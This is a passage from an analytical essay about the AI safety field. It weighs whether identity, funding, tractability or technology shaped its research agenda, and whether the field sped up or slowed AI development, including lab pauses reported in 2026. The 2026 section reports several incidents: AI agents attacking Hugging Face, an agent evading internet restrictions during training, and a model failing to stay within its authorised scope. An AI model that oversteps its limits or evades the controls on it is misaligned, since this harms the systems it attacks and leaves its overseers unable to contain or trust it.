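Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore want researchers who study either kind of harm to publish in the same places, and companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They also want safety funders to consider applicants who do not mention catastrophe.

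The weak point is the assumption that reviewers can recognise merit. Suppose one project reliably prevents 10 units of harm, while another has a 1% chance of preventing 2,000. The second prevents 20 units on average, but someone who judges projects by their results will see nothing from it 99 times out of 100. A field with its own budget can protect such work. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, makes a political version of this argument in Transformer. He worries that an "omnicause", a popular movement with room for everyone's concerns, would drop existential risk from the laws it wins. This could well happen, since existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll.

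But a protected budget also funds projects whose supposed 1% chance is really zero. The argument for such a budget was also stronger when hardly anyone worked on catastrophic risk. One keyword search that counts each paper once finds 351 AI safety papers from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025.

### A word that several groups share

Wang doubts that the field has one concept, and calls AI safety a boundary object. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term in 1989 for things, such as museum specimens, that different groups can use together while understanding them differently. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, used "safety" in connection with civil rights, lost jobs, biological weapons and foreign AI developers. People who cared about only one of these could still support the order. Limits on selling chips to China, which Wang considers mostly a matter of rivalry,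 could also pass as a safety measure.

People can easily disagree about what a word this loose means. In Britain for the 2023 summit, Vice President Kamala Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked whether that was not "existential for her". Wang interprets this as a challenge to say whose safety is at stake.

If Wang is right, the word alone cannot determine what everyone studies, and defining it precisely might end some useful alliances. But people have to settle on a definition when they decide what to fund or whom to invite, and that is when the field's identity can most influence its agenda.

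### Three rival explanations

Researchers may also choose topics because of funding, tractability (how easy a problem is to make progress on) or changes in AI technology. These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Identity | Topics linked to AI ethics stay out even when they are easy to study and someone will pay for it |
| Funding | Research follows grants, and shrinks when a donor leaves |
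| Tractability | Researchers gather where they can run clear experiments, even with few grants |
| Technology | Many topics rise or fall together soon after a new kind of AI system appears |

A dataset from July 2026 allows a rough test. It lists 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to mid-2026, such as new organisations, papers and grants, and gives yearly counts of papers by topic. Foundations and strategy, which includes philosophy and the mathematics of idealised agents, fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. Technical safety, which includes most experimental work, rose to about 60%.

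The percentages make the decline look steeper than it was. The old subjects account for six of the nine events in the first period (67%) and about five of the 82 in the last (6%). They did decline after the mid-2010s, when they had more events, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. But their share fell mainly because other work grew.

The dataset's author warns that the counts measure how much the author collected, which may differ from how much happened. The author covered 2024 and 2025 in far more detail than the early years, so a topic's share of events depends partly on where the author looked. The explanations for each rise and fall are the author's own interpretation.

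With that caveat, changes in technology explain the events of 2020 and 2021 well. Large language models were becoming the most likely route to advanced AI, and research on how they work internally and how to control them appeared while work on the theory of idealised agents declined. The author also attributes the growth in grants for AI governance, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, to ChatGPT. That explanation fits less well, because the grants had already reached $10.3 million in 2022 and ChatGPT came out on 30 November that year.

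Funding sometimes came before the research agenda. Open Philanthropy, long the field's largest donor, gave Redwood Research $9.4 million in 2021, and by 2023 Redwood had set out an agenda for controlling untrustworthy AI. Work on testing for dangerous abilities began before most of its funding. The group that became METR started in 2022, but almost all of the $96.7 million in grants for such tests dates from 2024 and 2025. Interpretability grew from 69 papers in 2021 to 657 in 2025 on only $1.04 million of recorded grants, about 37 times as many papers as the average topic would produce for that money. Funding may still explain this growth, because the figures omit the salaries that AI companies pay, and Anthropic employs many interpretability researchers.

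Tractability helps to explain why the field studies interpretability, since a student can take apart a small open model without a large grant. Its influence is hard to separate from that of technology, because new models made such experiments possible. But tractability cannot explain why the field did not take up bias, which researchers can measure in existing systems with standard tests. This omission is the best evidence for the identity explanation, although safety researchers could reply that AI ethicists were already studying bias.

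The dataset does not show which of those two readings is correct. Its author does not list bias, fairness or privacy among the research directions. That omission illustrates the operative concept that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe, but it does not explain why safety researchers left those subjects to others.

RLHF raises the same difficulty. The dataset's author thinks it dropped out of safety discussions because it had succeeded. Its faults were still worth studying, so it may have lost its place in the field because outsiders adopted it. Or safety researchers may have sensibly moved to problems that fewer people were working on.

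### Insularity and its defenders

Identity could also affect which topics researchers choose among those everyone accepts as AI safety, through friendships, shared donors and common reading. Celia Ford argued this in Transformer in December 2025. One of her examples is the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which Hendrycks called "misguided" and blamed on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. Natural language processing researchers complained that newcomers ignored academic conferences and kept rediscovering old methods.

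Recorded grants for interpretability add up to a small sum, which makes it harder to argue that grantmakers caused the topic's spread. Donors may still have promoted it through training programmes and general grants that do not mention it. It may also have spread without their help, because students often want to work on whatever the best-known people in a field are working on. That would be a social explanation, but one that has little to do with avoiding rival research programmes.

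Ford also points to how concentrated the funding is. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, so Ford's criticism comes from within the network it describes.

The field had reasons to build its own institutions. Until recently most academics considered its research "very fringe", according to David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. University departments were therefore also doing boundary work, and a researcher who wanted to study human extinction had to go elsewhere. Publishing outside academia is also faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Ford that even the quickest conferences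 take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields.

Several commenters on the Transformer article thought it was out of date. They said that training programmes now recruit well beyond effective altruism, and that most graduates of MATS, a leading programme, publish at mainstream conferences. Kevin Frazier had argued in Tech Policy Press in 2024 that the community's range of disciplines made it hard to dismiss as insular. None of them gives figures, and people from different disciplines can still read the same forum and apply to the same donor. Another commenter accepted that the field is insular but said this was necessary to get anything done quickly.

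Some safety researchers hope to get more scrutiny without giving up their own institutions. *An Alignment Journal* announces a peer-reviewed journal that would pay its reviewers and publish basic alignment research that existing outlets neglect. The journal would make the field less insular only if many reviewers came from outside it. Not everyone thinks peer review is worth the trouble. In an earlier forum discussion, *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, a commenter who had written several physics papers recalled only one useful reviewer comment, which pointed out a typo.

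These debates also produced the reverse of the critics' argument. Some people in the field chose their subjects partly because universities looked down on those subjects, which meant nobody else would do the work. For these researchers, a bad reputation made a topic more attractive.

### What other AI experts know about the field

If AI safety researchers mostly talk to one another, other AI researchers should know little about their ideas. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and got 111 responses. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

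Many respondents nevertheless agreed with the field's conclusions. 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 51% expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Specialists also commonly don't know some technical terms. For example, 41% of respondents had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning.

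People who knew the safety concepts tended to be more worried, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The evidence for this is thin. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. Respondents' opinions did not change significantly after Field had them read a short passage about AI, usually a warning about its dangers, though one passage is a weak test.

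Comparisons with safety researchers are weaker still. Their average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

The survey therefore shows that the field's concepts have not spread far. It cannot show whether other researchers avoid these concepts because of who uses them, since many may never have needed them.

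### Defining the field by its standards of evidence

A field can also define itself by what it accepts as proof. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, from July 2026, argues that safety research has to show what nobody can make a system do, whereas ordinary AI research shows what a system can do. Safety research also has to limit the worst case, while ordinary research can report average performance. If a million people each use a system once a day and it behaves well 99.9% of the time, it still fails a thousand of them daily.

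The paper proposes a code of eight principles, including independent checks and explicit records of uncertainty. It allows several levels of disclosure, so researchers can keep dangerous details private and still let someone inspect the evidence. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent check of its main claim, while nine discussed their limitations seriously. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The author coded the papers alone and did not compare them with other AI research, where such checks may be just as rare.

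Such a code could weaken the influence of identity, because it requires judging a claim by its evidence rather than by the kind of harm it concerns or the community it comes from. A careful demonstration that a lending system does not discriminate under any realistic conditions could meet the standard even if a famous laboratory's paper on deception failed it. But the code governs how researchers support a claim once they have chosen a topic, so a funder could apply it strictly and still never finance work on lending.

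### How much identity explains

On this evidence, identity explains the field's boundary better than it explains changes within the field. The move from theory to experiments follows the arrival of large language models so closely that it needs no social explanation. Outsiders also have much more influence than before. In 2024–2026, governments and companies account for half of the recorded events, so no single community can set the agenda.

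Bias is the main topic at the field's boundary whose treatment is not explained by funding, tractability or technology. Safety researchers may leave it out because of how they define their field, or because they sensibly leave it to people who already study it. The evidence so far is consistent with either explanation, or with some of both.

An experiment could separate the effect of a proposal's framing from that of its merit. Researchers could write two versions of a proposal for testing whether a model hides information from auditors, with the same methods and budget. One would cite AI ethics conferences and frame the problem as accountability, and the other would cite the Alignment Forum and frame it as deception. If reviewers at safety funders consistently scored the second version higher, merit could not explain the difference. The same test on reviewers from AI ethics would show whether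 they have the opposite preference.

Funders could help answer this question by releasing the scores of rejected applications, with the names removed. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 already provides a natural experiment on whether funding decides what the field studies. The fund had paid out $18.7 million for AI safety, and it collapsed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. If funding does decide, the topics that depended most on the fund should have shrunk over the next two years compared with similar topics that had other donors.

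## Has the safety field slowed AI development or sped it up?

Bankman-Fried worried about AI, but he put far more money into building it than into making it safe. His companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, almost 27 times what his FTX Future Fund paid out for AI safety. The two sums are not quite comparable, because investors, unlike grantmakers, hope to get their money back.

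Accelerationists complain that the safety field slows AI development, while some critics and some of the field's own members say it started the race. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. He was partly teasing, since he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for it.

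Whether the safety field slowed AI development or sped it up depends on when capable systems would have arrived without it. The size of the effect is the difference between that date and the date they actually arrived.

### Founding and funding the laboratories

Thiel and Tallinn backed DeepMind when few investors would consider a company that promised AGI. Without them its founders might have needed two or three more years to raise money, but probably not much longer, because interest in AI soon grew. In 2012 a neural network from Hinton's group in Toronto won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and that December Google, Microsoft and Baidu bid against each other for the group's three-person company. The safety field also supplied DeepMind with staff. Transformer describes how people who wanted to build highly intelligent AI for humanity's benefit went there in the early 2010s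 because it offered more resources and prestige than a university.

OpenAI owes more to the field's ideas. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and Musk read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that summer. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that December. Without the fear of AGI, its researchers would probably have worked at Google, Facebook or a university, and AI research would have continued. But those employers might have been slower to bet heavily on larger language models. People worried about safety helped make that bet at OpenAI, including Amodei, who led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

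Other companies' progress gives a rough idea of how much time OpenAI's bet on scale saved. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind trained a larger model by the end of that year, and Huawei and the South Korean company Naver announced models of similar size in spring 2021. These companies had seen that GPT-3 worked, so they would probably have taken longer without it. OpenAI's bet plausibly saved one to three years, but nobody can observe what would have happened without OpenAI.

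In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined its board. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. The grant's $10 million a year was about a third of OpenAI's spending in 2017, but it mattered much less after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. OpenAI's founders had also announced $1 billion in pledges, although donations came to only about $130 million. The grant therefore probably saved OpenAI months of fundraising at most. The partnership did not give the field lasting control. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, was among the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days.

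Amodei and several colleagues had already left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that they did not feel OpenAI's leaders took the dangers seriously, and described the years since as almost a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running a company. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million first investment round. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested.

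Anthropic's founders would probably have built large models somewhere else, but founding the company added a competitor whose effect has grown as its models have improved. Anthropic had no product in 2021, but by 2026 its releases put pressure on every other laboratory. Amodei has admitted that being ahead speeds up the field, and this applies most strongly now.

### ChatGPT and the warnings

The safety field also contributed RLHF, the training method behind ChatGPT, but this seems to have had only a small effect on the pace of development. Christiano argues that companies could have got similar results by imitating good examples, and several other companies had chatbots in 2022. Google had LaMDA, which it kept from the public, Anthropic had an early Claude, and the start-up Character.AI opened its chatbot to everyone in September, two months before ChatGPT. A popular chatbot would very likely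 have appeared in 2023 anyway. RLHF may have brought the boom forward by months, leading investors and rivals to commit money sooner.

Warnings about AGI may have had a larger effect, because saying that a technology could take over the world implies that it is worth having. In his 2023 Astral Codex Ten essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argued that nobody won the electricity "race" in a way that mattered for long. He thought people had picked up talk of an AI race from transhumanists without noticing the assumptions behind it. Transhumanists thought that unaligned AI could destroy humanity, in which case careful companies might need to build such powerful AI before careless ones did. They also thought that AI could compress centuries of progress into a few years, in which case even a short lead could be decisive.

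A warning about catastrophe can backfire if it also makes winning the race seem more valuable. Suppose racing raises a country's chance of winning by 30 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 5. If its leaders value winning at 15 and catastrophe at −100, the expected gain from racing is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 and the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the country should hold back. If a warning then convinces them that catastrophe would be twice as bad, at −200, and winning three times as valuable, at 45, the expected gain rises to 13.5 and the expected loss to 10, which now favours racing.

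Some politicians have adopted the idea that winning the AI race matters. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". It also describes a preprint from the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two competitors. In that model, a larger advantage for the winner makes an agreement rational in fewer situations.

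After November 2022, however, ChatGPT's popularity would have drawn governments and investors to AI whatever the safety field said. Its warnings probably made the most difference before then, when their much smaller audience included Musk and Altman.

### Why small effects can add up

People often defend each of these decisions by saying that someone else would soon have done the same. That may be likely for each decision but not for the whole series. Suppose DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a 70% chance of being promptly replaced by another company. If those chances are independent, the probability that all three would have been promptly replaced is 0.7³, or about 34%. The events were linked, because fear of Google's ownership of DeepMind was a reason to start OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI's leaders was a reason to start Anthropic.

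The safety field can have sped up AI development only to a limited extent. It did not invent the graphics chips, the neural networks of 2012 or the transformer, the design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that current language models use. With those available, some company would have trained large language models anyway. The record is consistent with an acceleration of several months to a few years, with OpenAI's founding as the largest contribution.

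### Slowing before 2026

There is little evidence that the field slowed AI down before 2026. The clearest cases are the delayed releases of GPT-2 and the first Claude. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, but none did so in response. Amodei still thinks the idea "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

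The field may have slowed AI more in China than in America. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The center's analysts recommended limits on China's access to advanced chips, and some of its staff later joined the Biden administration. The administration imposed such limits in October 2022, but officials also had military reasons for doing so and might well have acted without the center's work.

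Many accelerationists fear that safety rules will let China overtake the United States. In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander estimated that America had about ten times as much computing power as China, worth a lead of one to two years. He thought the effect of safety measures was so small by comparison that "even the sign is uncertain". He wrote this before any leading company had interrupted its training over safety.

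### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic moved in the other direction early in the year. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for matching safeguards to dangerous abilities, had committed it to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This follows from the belief that someone will build AGI anyway.

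In July employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The same month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a series of interruptions followed:

| Date | What the company did | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning for its latest models. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August | Security and alignment concerns |
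| 31 August | Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | To improve security and alignment |
| By 25 September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had evaded internet restrictions during training |
| 28 September (press report) | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
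| 30 November | Anthropic said it had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January | To improve security and alignment, with no incident behind the decision |

*OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported the August pause as a slowdown in both development and releases. The day before, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) had compared the situation to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement.

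By 11 September Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" the next day. He wrote that he had changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, as it increasingly helped to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. He wanted outside evaluators, and he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. After that, he wanted to try to reach an agreement with China.

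His rivals committed to less than the headlines suggested, and neither Altman nor Musk accepted the whole plan. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman endorsed pacing and promised to let evaluators in, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right".

On 30 November Amodei proposed a legal speed limit that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. Hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The paper proposes setting these limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower scores are better, and a score of 10 is equivalent to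 guessing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI also wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

### How much the pauses slowed progress

Most of the interruptions were short, and the companies kept releasing products. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

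The best measurement of Anthropic's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on internal data and staff interviews. The nonprofit estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, while the industry was debating whether to slow down.

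At that rate, a six-week delay is small. If Anthropic had made no progress for six weeks of the year, it would still have made about 1.7 years' worth of progress at its old pace (1.9 × 46/52). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that the company continued research on a smaller scale, so it lost less than six weeks of progress. Amodei still calls the delay "very substantial", because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks can greatly affect Anthropic's position in the race but hardly change when the industry reaches a given capability.

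The proposed speed limit could do more. Judging by when those three models finished, Anthropic has been completing a new model about every six weeks. With a 14-day wait, its researchers would always have a model less than two months old. If every new model counted as advancing the frontier, a 90-day wait would keep them at least two models behind the latest. The longer wait would weaken the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next, but it wouldn't reduce what older models and people contribute.

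Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind METR's figures because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this drawback in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give others a roadmap for going faster. Even measuring the race honestly could therefore speed it up, which is a new form of the capabilities externalities problem.

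METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Cotra, who works at METR, went further and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

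### Sincerity and self-interest

Many people doubted the companies' motives. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, and Amodei's second essay came out eleven days later. The sceptical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can confirm the new one. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in its October share prospectus, before presenting it to the public as responsible leadership.

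That disclosure is some evidence that the delay was real, since a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. Anthropic's share price is less informative. It rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway.

Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests a commercial reason to slow down, since spending billions to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Another possible motive is to keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, argues that only companies with large legal teams can afford to comply with such rules. He adds that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development,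 according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead, so a sincere leader and a selfish one could easily make the same proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but objects to letting the leading company set the pace. This objection does not depend on anyone's motives, because a sincere executive can also misjudge what is safe, especially when the mistake is profitable.

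A company's motives would be easiest to judge when slowing down hurts it and does not bind its rivals. By that standard the record is mixed. Anthropic delayed its next model while Google continued, and Amodei says the company gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back Claude Mythos from February to June. But its February policy allows it to continue when it has no significant lead, which is when restraint would hurt it most. The simplest reading is that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about the danger and also prefer remedies their company can survive.

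### What happens to the boundary

Wanting AI to slow down no longer separates the safety field from the laboratories when Amodei and Altman also ask for a slower pace. Accelerationists who call safety researchers "decels" would now have to apply the label to the heads of the companies they admire for moving fast. People who want to stop AI development can point out that those companies are still training more capable models.

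The executives have instead drawn new boundaries. Amodei distinguishes pacing from pausing and says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. This lets him agree with critics about the danger while rejecting their remedy. The distinction is real, but drawing it is also boundary work in Gieryn's sense.

Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, staff may not use a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable, but they may use it immediately for alignment, security and other safety work. Someone must therefore decide every day which research counts as safety work. Anthropic has counted RLHF as alignment research, for example, though it also makes models more useful. A broader definition of safety exempts more research, so the rule slows the company less.

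### Evidence that would decide the net effect

For the early years, historians could ask which investors DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic approached, which of them refused, and what the founders planned to do if they failed. They could also measure how long companies with no roots in the safety field took to reproduce each advance. Where those companies had learned from the original, the lag would be a minimum estimate of the acceleration.

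For 2026, embedded evaluators could record planned and actual training dates, the computing power used and the scores of unreleased models. A company that didn't pause could then serve as a comparison. In an invented example, Anthropic's models gain 2.5 points a month on a capability index before a delay and 1.5 during it, while Google's monthly gain falls from 1.6 to 1.5. Subtracting Google's drop of 0.1 from Anthropic's drop of 1.0 gives an estimated slowdown from the delay of about 0.9 points a month. The comparison would fail if Google sped up to exploit the delay, or slowed down because its rival had. Evaluators would also have to keep measuring after the delay, since a company that saves up ideas and chips during a pause may catch up quickly.

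The two effects could then be compared in months. If the field brought today's models forward by a year, it would take almost nine six-week delays to cancel that out, and each would have to hold back the whole frontier. A delay at one company does not hold back the frontier if another company reaches the same capability on schedule. The accelerationists' charge that the field slows AI development would become much more plausible if a law imposed long waits on every laboratory and capabilities grew more slowly across the industry.
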